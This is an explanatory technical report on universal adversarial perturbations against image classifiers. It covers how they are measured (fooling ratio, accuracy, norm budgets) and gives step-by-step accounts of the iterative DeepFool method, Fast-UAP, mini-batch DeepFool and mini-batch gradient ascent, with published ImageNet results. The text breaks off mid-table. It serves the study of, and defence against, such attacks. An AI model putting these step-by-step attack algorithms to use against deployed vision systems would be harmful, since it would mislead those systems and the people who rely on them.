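# Algorithms for universal adversarial perturbations and how efficient they are

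## What a universal perturbation is and how its success is measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ostrich" or "mixing bowl". The classifiers in this report are deep neural networks trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern of pixel changes that makes such a network return a different label when added unchanged to almost any photograph. Several families of algorithms compute these patterns, and they differ widely in efficiency and in how many images' labels the patterns change.

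The idea grew out of attacks on single images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a correctly labelled image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, that makes the network label x + r as l. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose numerical optimiser. They succeeded on every image they tried, and the altered images, now called adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. A sizeable fraction also misled networks with different designs or training data.

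Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such faint changes are enough. Suppose a unit multiplies n pixel values by n weights and adds up the products. Changing every pixel value by a small amount ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the output by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε. A colour photograph has over a hundred thousand pixel values, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. They used the same reasoning to derive a one-step attack, which computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and multiplies by ε.

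Both attacks start from scratch for each new picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, usually dated 2017, when it appeared at the CVPR conference), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked instead for one pattern that would work on all pictures. It is not obvious that one exists, since the shortest way across the decision boundary (the surface where the classifier's answer switches) differs from image to image. Their explanation is that these directions overlap. They collected the shortest boundary-crossing vectors for many images and found that a low-dimensional subspace contains most of them. A random vector from that subspace changed the label of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole image space.

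### The two conditions

Write k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, and μ for the distribution of natural images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues want a vector v that satisfies

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ.

The first condition limits the size of the pattern. The second requires the pattern to change the label of at least a share 1 − δ of all images, which is four in five when δ = 0.2. Many later papers use δ for the perturbation itself and ε for the limit, but *CaptionFool* (2026), on attacks against image-captioning models, still gives the same formulation.

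A universal perturbation v need not be the smallest possible, or unique. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images five times and got five different patterns, nearly perpendicular to one another (no normalised inner product exceeded 0.1). Under the second condition, any change in the network's answer counts, regardless of the image's true label. A stricter variant, the targeted attack, requires x + v to receive one particular label chosen in advance.

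### Norms, the budget of 10, and projection

The subscript p in the first condition denotes the norm used to measure the perturbation's size. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set ξ = 10 for the l-infinity norm and ξ = 2,000 for the l2 norm, with pixel values running from 0 to 255.

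These budgets allow different patterns. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, has 150,528 values. A pattern that changes every value by 10 has an l2 norm of about 3,880, nearly double the l2 budget. Spread evenly, the l2 budget changes each value by only about 5, but it also allows large changes to a few pixels. Success under one norm is therefore a poor guide to success under the other. The original pattern for CaffeNet changed more labels under l-infinity (93.3%, against 85.6% under l2), while the one for VGG-16 changed more under l2 (90.3%, against 78.3% under l-infinity).

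The limit of 10 was set in proportion to the norms of typical images. The average image has an l-infinity norm of about 250 and an l2 norm of about 50,000, so each budget is roughly 4% of the corresponding norm, a figure also given in the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the result quasi-imperceptible and printed example photographs in support. Later papers kept the number so that results could be compared. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) used both budgets, *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) gives fair comparison as its reason for using 10, and *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) calls 10 the most common choice. Papers that scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 write it as 10/255.

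This budget is generous by the standards of single-image attacks. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that a budget of 2 is often enough to degrade an ordinary classifier considerably when the attacker can tailor the change to each image. The l-infinity budget also does not restrict how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ, so smoothness must be measured separately.

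An algorithm that builds v step by step will eventually exceed the budget. Projection replaces v with the permitted vector nearest to it in Euclidean distance. For the l2 ball, this scales all entries by the same factor. With a limit of 2,000, a vector of length 2,500 is multiplied by 0.8 and keeps its direction. For the l-infinity ball, projection clips each entry separately. With a limit of 10, values above 10 become 10, values below −10 become −10, and the rest stay the same, so (14, −3, 25, −11) becomes (10, −3, 10, −10).

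Clipping of this kind changes the direction of the pattern, and an entry at the limit can grow no further. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that their patterns reached the limit quickly, after which further updates were futile. Instead of clipping, the pseudocode in Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, divides the pattern by its norm and multiplies by the budget, which would turn the four entries above into (5.6, −1.2, 10, −4.4). This preserves the relative sizes of the entries but leaves most pixels well below the limit. Two papers that both report a budget of 10 can therefore change most pixels by quite different amounts.

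### Fooling ratio and accuracy under attack

The fooling ratio measures the second condition on a finite set of test images. It is the fraction of images for which k(x + v) differs from k(x). Accuracy under attack is the fraction of perturbed images that the classifier labels correctly. A rise in the fooling ratio does not always bring an equal fall in accuracy, because a perturbation can also change a wrong label to the true one.

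Suppose a classifier labels seven of ten test images correctly and three wrongly. Pattern A makes four of the correct answers wrong but also corrects two of the three wrong ones. Pattern B makes five correct answers wrong and leaves the three wrong ones unchanged.

| Number of images, out of ten | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before, wrong after | 4 | 5 |
| Correct before and after | 3 | 2 |
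| Wrong before, correct after | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong before, same wrong label after | 1 | 3 |
| **Fooling ratio** | 60% | 50% |
| **Accuracy under attack** | 50% | 20% |

Pattern A is stronger when measured by fooling ratio, but pattern B is much stronger when measured by accuracy, since A lowers the classifier's accuracy only from 70% to 50%. Changes from one wrong label to another would widen the gap between the two measures further, because they raise the fooling ratio without changing accuracy.

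Shafahi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70.9% for VGG16 on clean images. A fooling ratio of 78.3% is then compatible with any accuracy under attack from zero to about 51%. The upper end is hardly plausible, because the pattern would have to correct every one of the network's original errors. If it corrects few of them, accuracy cannot be much above 21.7%, the share of images whose label did not change. So fooling ratio and accuracy under attack probably agree broadly for strong patterns, but converting one into the other requires the underlying counts.

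Shafahi and colleagues preferred accuracy for this reason. The fooling ratio remains common, although they remarked in 2018 that it had become uncommon. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) calls it the most widely adopted metric, and papers from 2023 and 2025 still report it. Mopuri and colleagues argue that fooling should measure how much the perturbation changes the model's output, regardless of the true label, so that a mediocre but stable classifier gets credit for its stability. The fooling ratio is also practical because it can be computed without true labels.

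*Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) raises a different objection, that the ratio ignores what the new label is, so a change to a visually similar category counts as much as a change to an absurd one. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar-image recognition, defines "fooling rate" differently, over only the images that the classifier originally got right. By that definition, pattern A scores 4 out of 7 and pattern B scores 5 out of 7, which reverses their ranking again.

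Any of these figures should be compared with a random-noise baseline. Mopuri and colleagues filled a pattern with random values between −10 and 10 and recorded fooling ratios from 8.4% for VGG-19 to 12.9% for CaffeNet. Random noise alone therefore changes the label of roughly one image in ten.

### The ImageNet protocol, white-box results and transfer

Most experiments follow the set-up of the original paper, using the version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories of photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each pattern from 10,000 training images, ten per category on average, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images, which they had not used in the computation. Later papers usually draw exactly ten per category. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) does so, and tests on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet152,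 all designed in 2015 or earlier. Using these networks keeps results comparable across the years but provides little information about newer ones.

At this sample size, a universal perturbation works almost as well on test images as on training images. The original perturbation for VGG-16 fooled the network on 78.5% of the images used to compute it and on 78.3% of the validation images. Studies depart from this protocol often enough that their setups need checking. For example, Shafahi and colleagues used 5,000 training images, and Weng and colleagues used 20,000.

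These are white-box results, meaning that the attacker computed the pattern on the network under test, with full access to its weights. Transfer is success against a network other than the surrogate on which the attacker computed the pattern. The formula for the fooling ratio stays the same, but uses the second network's labels instead of the first's. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their patterns on six networks and found that a higher white-box ratio did not always mean better transfer. The pattern from VGG-19 fooled VGG-19 on 77.8% of images, the closely related VGG-16 on 73.5%, ResNet-152 on 58.0% and GoogLeNet on 53.6%. The pattern from ResNet-152 fooled ResNet-152 on 84.0% of images, but each of the other five networks on only 45.5% to 50.5%.

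All six networks were trained on the same ImageNet data. Mopuri and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the target network's training data is still fairly well informed, so they call such tests semi white-box. By their stricter definition, a black-box attacker has access to neither the target network nor a large set of its training images.

### What "efficient" can mean

Applying a universal perturbation takes one addition per image. Most of the computation goes into finding the perturbation, which an attacker does only once. For this reason, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, describe universal perturbations as needing much less computation than attacks that start over for every image. Speed matters more to a defender, because training a network to resist universal perturbations requires updated perturbations as the network's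 weights change. Shafahi and colleagues report that earlier work had judged this infeasible because each perturbation took so many iterations to compute.

The simplest measure of efficiency is running time in seconds, but it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. Counting gradient computations avoids this problem, with one unit being a forward and backward pass of one image through the network. Counts of epochs (passes over the training set) or of updates to the pattern are poor substitutes, because algorithms can do different amounts of work in each epoch or update. In the 2023 paper on gradient aggregation, the baseline computes one gradient over a batch of 250 images before each update, which is 250 units. On the VGG and ResNet networks, the new method computes 100 gradients over batches of ten before its corresponding update, which is 1,000 units. Both make the same number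 of these updates, so the new method does four times the work.

Memory is a separate constraint. A backward pass needs the intermediate values for every image in the batch, so large batches run quickly but only on a graphics card with enough memory to hold those values. Methods that train a second network to generate the pattern also need memory for that network.

Algorithms also differ in how many training images they need. With the original algorithm, 500 images, fewer than one per category, were enough to fool GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* describes a method that exceeds 60% with 64 images, and the basic form of Mopuri and colleagues' method uses none. Using fewer images does not necessarily reduce computation. When Shafahi and colleagues varied the size of the training set, they made 100 passes over 500 images but only ten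 over their larger sets, so the 500 images required 50,000 image gradients, as many as a set of 5,000. The attack was markedly stronger once the images outnumbered the 1,000 categories.

The time, images and gradients an algorithm needs mean little unless its success rate is reported too. A pattern of random noise needs no gradients or images and takes a few milliseconds to make, but it fools a network only about one time in ten. Shafahi and colleagues report both time and success. They ran the original algorithm and their own gradient method on the same 5,000 images for ten epochs each. On InceptionV1, the original took 9,856 seconds and reduced the network's accuracy on the validation images to 40.7%, while theirs took 482 seconds and reduced it to 19.8%. On VGG16, the original took 6,076 seconds and reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while theirs took 953 seconds and reduced it to 22.5%. They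 describe their method as "13 times faster", which is the average of a ratio of about 20 and one of about 6. Since their method also reduced accuracy further, its speed advantage at equal success should be larger still.

The accuracy gap deserves more caution because an accuracy of 36.0% on VGG16 is hard to reconcile with the 78.3% fooling ratio that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published for that architecture. The two figures could both be true only if the pattern had corrected about half of the network's original errors. More likely, the rerun, which used half the images and a fixed ten epochs, produced a weaker pattern than the original algorithm can produce with more images and epochs.

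## The original algorithm and its direct speed-ups

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal algorithm on DeepFool, an attack on single images that three of them had published earlier. DeepFool finds a short step that takes one image across the classifier's decision boundary. The universal algorithm applies DeepFool to one training image after another and adds up the steps. Result tables usually list the algorithm as "UAP", and Chaubey and colleagues call it the "Iterative Deep Fool Algorithm". "Iterative DeepFool method" is a clearer name than "UAP" because the algorithm's successors also produce universal perturbations.

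### The loop

The algorithm takes a set X of training images, the classifier k, the budget ξ and the share δ of images that may keep their labels. It works as follows.

1. Set v to zero.
2. Take the next training image xᵢ. If k(xᵢ + v) already differs from k(xᵢ), skip this image.
3. Otherwise, find the shortest step r, in Euclidean length, for which k(xᵢ + v + r) differs from k(xᵢ).
4. Add r to v and project the sum back into the budget.
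5. After the last image, measure the fooling ratio on X. If it exceeds 1 − δ, stop. If not, go through the images again.

The search in line 3 starts from the perturbed image xᵢ + v, so r covers only the distance that remains after v is added. Line 2 compares the network's prediction for xᵢ + v with its prediction for xᵢ, so the algorithm needs no true labels. Line 3 always minimises the Euclidean length of r, even when line 4 uses an l-infinity budget.

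This combination can waste part of a step. Suppose images have only two pixel values, the l-infinity budget is 10, and v = (9, −4). For the next image, DeepFool returns the step (3, 2). The sum is (12, −2), which clipping turns into (10, −2), so v has moved by (1, 2) instead of (3, 2). If the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to (3, 2), this movement covers only 7/13 of the distance to it. The image keeps its old label, and the algorithm doesn't return to it until the next pass.

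A step can also stop v from fooling earlier images, because line 4 changes v without rechecking them. This is why the algorithm usually needs several passes and why the order of the images matters. Each step starts from the v that the previous images produced, so reshuffling the same images produced very different patterns for GoogLeNet.

### How DeepFool finds a step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a linear classifier with two labels. It computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and returns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. A step r reaches this surface from x if w·(x + r) + b = 0, or equivalently if

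w·r = −f(x).

The product w·r can never be larger in size than ‖w‖‖r‖, so r must have a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖. Only a step parallel to w attains this minimum. Substituting r = cw gives c‖w‖² = −f(x), and therefore

r = −f(x)·w/‖w‖².

With w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10, for example, the step is (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2.

A linear classifier with many labels computes one score per label, fₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ, and returns the label with the highest score. If c is the current label, the boundary between c and another label k lies where their scores are equal. The formula for two labels then applies to the difference between the scores, and the distance to this boundary is

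|fₖ(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖wₖ − w_c‖.

DeepFool computes this distance for every other label and steps to the nearest boundary, which may not be the boundary with the second-highest-scoring label. Suppose label A trails the current label by 6 points and label B trails it by 4. If the weight difference has length 3 for A and length 1 for B, the boundary with A is at distance 2 and the boundary with B is at distance 4, so DeepFool steps towards A.

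A deep network's scores are not linear functions of the pixels, so DeepFool approximates each score by its tangent at the current point, using the gradient of fₖ in place of wₖ. It takes the step that would be exact if the scores equaled these tangents, computes new scores and gradients at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. With two labels, this is Newton's method for finding the zero of a function, applied in many dimensions. Because the sequence often converges to a point on the boundary itself, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total step by 1.02 to push the image across.

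The procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the shortest step, but in practice its steps are very short. On ImageNet they averaged 0.27% of the image's Euclidean length for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. The one-step gradient-sign attack needed 3.5% and 4.7%, at the lowest strength that fooled 90% of the images. An average image has a length of 50,000, so a 0.27% step is about 135 long. The universal l2 budget of 2,000 is about fifteen times that.

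DeepFool also has a version for the l-infinity norm, which changes every pixel value by the same amount in each step. The iterative DeepFool method uses the Euclidean version under both budgets.

### What the algorithm achieved

With an l-infinity budget of 10, the patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled networks on between 77.8% (VGG-19) and 93.7% (VGG-F) of the ImageNet validation images. With an l2 budget of 2,000, the range was narrower, from 82.0% (GoogLeNet) to 90.3% (VGG-16). The table shows the l-infinity results for every pair of networks, in percent. White-box ratios are for patterns tested on the network they were computed for, and the last column averages the other five ratios in each row.

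| Pattern computed on | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 50.4 |
| CaffeNet | 74.0 | 93.3 | 47.7 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 42.9 |
| VGG-16 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 62.4 |
| VGG-19 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
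| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 84.0 | 47.1 |

Every pattern fooled every network on at least 39% of the images, about four times the rate of random noise. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the hardest networks to fool in the white-box test, yet their patterns transferred best. Transfer ratios above 70% occurred only between similar networks, VGG-16 with VGG-19 and VGG-F with CaffeNet. An attacker who did not know the target network would therefore have done better with the VGG-19 pattern than with the VGG-F pattern, unless the target resembled VGG-F, even though the VGG-F pattern had a higher fooling rate in the white-box test.

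The perturbations also pushed images towards a small number of labels, although the algorithm does not target particular labels. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each label to the label that most of its images received after the perturbation. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most arrows led to one dominant label. The researchers suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space.

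The fooling ratio rose with the number of training images. On GoogLeNet, 500 images were enough for a ratio above 30%. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that around 2,000 were enough for at least 50%. Some later re-runs under other conditions produced lower ratios than those published.

A network cannot easily learn to resist all these patterns, because reshuffling yields new ones at will. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten patterns for VGG-F and trained the network for five more epochs, adding one of the ten to each training image with probability one half. A new pattern then fooled the retrained network on 76.2% of the validation images, down from 93.7%. When they repeated this with ten fresh patterns, the fooling rate rose to 80.0%. Their conference poster gives 79% after a third round.

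### Why one pattern can fool most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues base their explanation on the directions in which images can cross the decision boundary. The shortest step r(x) from an image to the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary where it arrives, since otherwise a slightly tilted step would be shorter. If these perpendicular vectors, called normals, pointed in unrelated directions for different images, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise that fools most images, roughly 20,000 in Euclidean length, but the algorithm succeeded with a perturbation a tenth as long.

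To look for a relation, they computed r(x) for many validation images on CaffeNet, scaled each vector to length 1, and made the vectors the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix measure how much of the collection lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For a linear classifier with two labels, all normals are parallel, so only one singular value is nonzero. For randomly oriented vectors, the singular values decline slowly. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, so a low-dimensional subspace contains most of the normals.

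They then tested whether this subspace helps to fool images that were not used to construct it. The first 100 singular vectors span a subspace of 100 dimensions, within an image space of more than 150,000. All vectors in the test had a Euclidean length of 2,000.

| Perturbation of l2 norm 2,000 on CaffeNet | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|
| Random vector from the whole image space | about 10% |
| Random vector from the 100-dimensional subspace | about 38% |
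| Pattern from the iterative DeepFool method | about 85% |

The second row is good evidence that different images are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. The perturbation has the same length as in the first row and is tested on new images, so neither a larger perturbation nor overfitting can account for the increase. But the subspace alone accounts for less than half of the computed pattern's success. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the rest to the algorithm, which picks a particularly effective direction inside the subspace instead of a random one. The three percentages cannot confirm this, because they do not measure how much of the computed pattern lies in the subspace. The test also covers only one network and the l2 norm, while most later comparisons use l-infinity.

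The conference poster compares the universal perturbation with five others of equal length, including random noise, the DeepFool step for a single image, and the sum of such steps over the training images. These five fooled between 2% and 45% of the images. At least one simpler construction therefore did slightly better than a random vector from the subspace, which tempers the earlier result.

A random vector points away from an image's nearest boundary as often as towards it. If the boundaries were flat, it would on average push at most half of the images across their nearest one. A ratio of 38% is consistent with flat boundaries, but 85% requires either a well-chosen direction or boundaries of another shape.

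Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, argue that the shape of the decision boundary matters most. They first consider flat boundaries, assuming that each image lies at distance 1 from its boundary and that all normals lie in a subspace of m dimensions. They prove that there is then a vector v of length at most √(em)/δ, where e is Euler's number, such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images. For m = 100 and δ = 0.2, this length is 82 times the distance to the boundary. With CaffeNet's average distance of about 135, it is roughly 11,000, more than five times the l2 budget that sufficed in practice. The theorem is also weaker because it lets the attacker choose between v and −v for each image, whereas a universal perturbation has a fixed sign.

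The second model allows the boundary to curve. In some directions it bends around the image, so a perturbation along one of them reaches the boundary sooner than it would reach a flat one, whichever sign it has. If many images share such directions, one vector can move most of them across the boundary with the same sign. For images at distance 1 from the boundary and a shared subspace of m such directions with curvature κ, the required length is roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, which decreases as the curvature increases.

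They tested this on LeNet, a small network, with 32-by-32-pixel images from CIFAR-10. They averaged the second derivatives that describe the boundary's curvature near 100 training images, and took the directions of greatest average curvature. Random vectors from the resulting subspace fooled nearly 85% of the validation images and were one fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool most images. The iterative DeepFool method achieved a comparable ratio but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

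Plots of the boundary for CaffeNet support the same account. The pattern from the iterative method pointed in strongly curved directions, although the algorithm is not designed to seek curvature, while the boundary was nearly flat in random directions. The account also suggests that reshuffling produces so many different patterns because any random vector from the curved subspace can work. Shared normals are therefore probably only part of the explanation for deep networks. But the strongest numerical test of curvature comes from a small network, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the reduction in the number of images needed without comparing running times.

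### Where the time goes

DeepFool is faster than the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues but slower than the one-step gradient-sign attack. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on a network for handwritten digits, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, while the optimisation method took more than 4 seconds. On ImageNet, using a GTX 750 Ti graphics card, DeepFool took 510 milliseconds per image for CaffeNet and 800 for GoogLeNet, and the gradient-sign attack took a tenth as long. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* counts DeepFool among the slower attacks and gives this as a reason why the universal algorithm is slow.

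Most of the computation goes into gradients. DeepFool's pseudocode finds the nearest boundary by comparing the current label with every other one, which on ImageNet takes 1,000 gradients for each linear approximation. An implementation can avoid much of this computation by considering only the highest-scoring labels. DeepFool repeats the approximation until the label changes, which usually takes fewer than three rounds.

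The universal algorithm runs this inner loop for every training image that v does not yet fool. At 800 milliseconds per image, a pass over 10,000 images would take 2.2 hours if none could be skipped. Later passes should be faster, because an image that v already fools needs only a prediction. Newer hardware shortens all these times, but the algorithm makes poor use of a graphics card's ability to process many images at once, because it must update v on one image before it can start on the next.

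The loop is not guaranteed to end. DeepFool only approximates the shortest step, because finding it is a non-convex problem. Clipping can then shorten the step, and later steps can reverse its effect. The published pattern for VGG-19 fooled 77.8% of the images it was trained on. If that was the most the algorithm could reach, a run with a target of 80% would never have stopped. Implementations therefore add a second stopping rule. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library of attacks and defences that limits the number of iterations. The library also accepts other untargeted single-image attacks in place of DeepFool, so a user can trade some accuracy in each step for speed without changing the outer loop.

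### Fast-UAP: steps that point the same way

Dai and Shu (2019), in *Fast-UAP*, keep the loop and change how it selects a step. Their criticism is that the shortest step for one image takes no account of the direction in which v already points. Successive steps can partly cancel, and v then grows slowly. The length of a sum of two vectors a and b depends on the angle θ between them:

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos θ.

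If v = (6, 0), adding the step (−3, 4) gives (3, 4), which shortens v from length 6 to 5. Adding (4, 3) instead gives (10, 3), which lengthens v to about 10.4. Both steps have length 5, and the cosines of their angles with v are −0.6 and 0.8, respectively.

The effect accumulates over many images. If every step had CaffeNet's average length of about 135 and pointed the same way, v would reach a length of 2,000 after 15 steps. If each step were perpendicular to the current v, it would take about 220 steps, because the length would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. Actual steps vary in length, and their directions lie between these two cases or even point backwards, but the calculation shows how many steps alignment could save.

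Fast-UAP uses the ordinary shortest step for the first image. For each later image that v does not fool, it uses the label-changing step with the largest cosine similarity to v. It then adds this step to v and clips the result to the range from −10 to 10, as before. It reshuffles the images before every pass. Taken literally, the rule has a trivial solution whenever a longer version of v would fool the image, because a step that stretches v has a cosine of 1. A practical version has to restrict the candidates, for instance to the steps that DeepFool already computes towards the different labels.

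Random noise is weak even at full strength, so a longer perturbation helps only if it points in a good direction. This makes the case for aligned steps stronger than length alone would, because v already points in a direction that works on earlier images. But the benefit must shrink as entries reach the limit. In the example, the first entry of (10, 3) can't grow any further.

Dai and Shu compared the two algorithms on five ImageNet networks, using 10,000 training images and a GTX 1050 Ti graphics card. To reach a fooling ratio of 60% on DenseNet-121, the original algorithm took about 5,100 seconds and Fast-UAP about 1,500, making Fast-UAP 3.4 times as fast. To reach 60% on ResNet-50, the original needed about 6,500 training images and Fast-UAP about 2,500. Dai and Shu chose these two cases as examples, but Fast-UAP was faster and used fewer images on all five networks.

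They also let both algorithms run until the fooling ratio stopped rising. The table gives the results in percent. The transfer columns show the average fooling ratio on the other four networks.

| Network | Original, white-box | Fast-UAP, white-box | Original, average transfer | Fast-UAP, average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 81.5 | 90.7 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.0 | 94.9 | 21.6 | 29.2 |
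| VGG-16 | 77.3 | 84.5 | 62.1 | 70.9 |
| VGG-19 | 76.1 | 80.4 | 60.6 | 67.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 89.6 | 49.9 | 57.6 |

The white-box gain averages 7.3 percentage points and the transfer gain 8.7. The abstract reports 8% to 9% for both, which slightly overstates the white-box result. Dai and Shu do not know why aligned steps raise the final ratio as well as the speed, and leave the question to future work. Aligned steps may bring more pixel values to the limit, making the finished pattern stronger within the same budget.

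Their figures for the original algorithm also differ from those in the 2017 paper. On GoogLeNet, their pattern fooled the network on 87.0% of images, compared with 78.9% in 2017, but it fooled VGG-16 on only 20.7%, compared with 39.2%. Differences in network weights or implementation could explain this, so comparisons within their table are safer than comparisons with the 2017 figures. But the table doesn't show how much results vary over reshuffled runs, although shuffling is known to change the pattern.

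The conference paper *An Optimized Algorithm for Speeding up Universal Adversarial Perturbation Generation* (2021) proposes the same selection by direction and tests it on ImageNet. It too reports better efficiency and fewer training images than the original algorithm, but "nearly the same fooling rate". Both papers therefore report savings in time and images, while only Dai and Shu report a higher fooling ratio.

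### Mini-batch DeepFool

Fast-UAP still processes one image at a time. *Fast Universal Adversarial Perturbation* instead uses an attack called multiDeepFool, which computes a perturbation for a whole batch of images, so the universal algorithm can update v once per batch. With batches of 50, a pass over 10,000 images would involve at most 200 updates, and the graphics card could compute the gradients for all 50 images in parallel.

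A joint step can also produce a shorter perturbation than separate steps. Suppose two images have flat boundaries, both at distance 2, the first in direction (1, 0) and the second in direction (0.6, 0.8). Starting from v = 0, the original algorithm adds (2, 0) for the first image. This brings the second image 1.2 closer to its boundary, and the algorithm covers the remaining 0.8 with the step (0.48, 0.64). The result is (2.48, 0.64), which has length 2.56. The shortest vector that takes both images to their boundaries is (2, 1), which has length 2.24. The joint step also needs the gradients at only one point. In a deep network, the gain is less certain because the gradients change along the way and there may be no single short step that suits every image in a large batch.

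The paper's abstract claims higher efficiency than the original algorithm with nearly the same fooling ratio, but gives no times, image counts or ratios. There is therefore much less evidence for mini-batch DeepFool than for Fast-UAP, even though batching removes the more basic obstacle to speed.

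## Gradient ascent on mini-batches

Mini-batch DeepFool still has to search for the decision boundary before it can update the pattern. Shafahi and colleagues removed this search by treating the universal perturbation as the solution of a single optimisation problem. They solve it much as engineers train a network, using gradients of a loss function on small batches of images. However, they keep the weights fixed and change the pattern v to raise the loss, rather than changing the weights to lower it.

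### The objective and the update

A classifier's loss on an image measures how poorly its output fits the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to that label. The loss is near zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows as p falls. For N training images xᵢ, the problem is to

maximise L(v) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(xᵢ + v), subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ.

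The average loss is a better objective for gradient ascent than the fooling ratio because it responds to every small change in v. The fooling ratio counts changed labels, so a tiny change to v usually leaves it the same, which gives no direction for the next step.

The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Take the next mini-batch B of training images and add the current v to each.
2. Compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to v, g = (1/|B|) Σ ∇ᵥ ℓ(xᵢ + v).
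3. Replace v with v + α·sign(g), where α is the step size.
4. Project v back into the budget.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of passes over the training images.

Suppose a batch holds two images of three pixel values each, with gradients (0.4, −0.1, 0.02) and (−0.1, −0.3, 0.04). Their average is (0.15, −0.2, 0.03), which has signs (1, −1, 1). With α = 1 and v = (10, −4, 3), the sign step gives (11, −5, 4), and clipping at 10 gives (10, −5, 4). The first image alone would have given the same step, but the second alone would have lowered the first entry of v. Mini-batch ascent averages the two gradients before updating v, whereas the iterative DeepFool method would have processed the images one at a time.

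*Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* calls this algorithm SPGD, for stochastic projected gradient descent, although it performs gradient ascent on the loss. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* calls it SGD-UAP.

Every image in a batch receives the same v, so a graphics card can compute all their gradients in parallel. Each image needs only one forward and one backward pass. With batches of 128, going through 5,000 images once takes 40 updates, compared with up to 5,000 for the original algorithm.

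Shafahi and colleagues add that stochastic gradient methods have convergence guarantees when the step size shrinks over time, and that the loop around DeepFool has none. This advantage is limited. Their ImageNet runs used sign steps with a step size of 1, which the standard guarantee for plain gradient steps does not cover. For a deep network, convergence also means only that no small change to v raises the loss further, so a much stronger perturbation may exist elsewhere within the size limit.

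The choice of label affects what the algorithm optimises. Shafahi and colleagues use the ordinary training loss, which depends on the true labels, and report accuracy. The 2023 paper on gradient aggregation instead uses the network's own prediction on the clean image as the label. This requires no labelled data and targets the fooling ratio more directly, because it also pushes the network to change predictions that were already wrong.

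### Why the loss needs a cap

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because −log p grows without bound as p, the probability the network assigns to the correct label, approaches zero. A single image could therefore in principle raise the average loss to any value while the network still labelled all the others correctly.

| | Losses on three images | Mean loss | Mean loss with a cap of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
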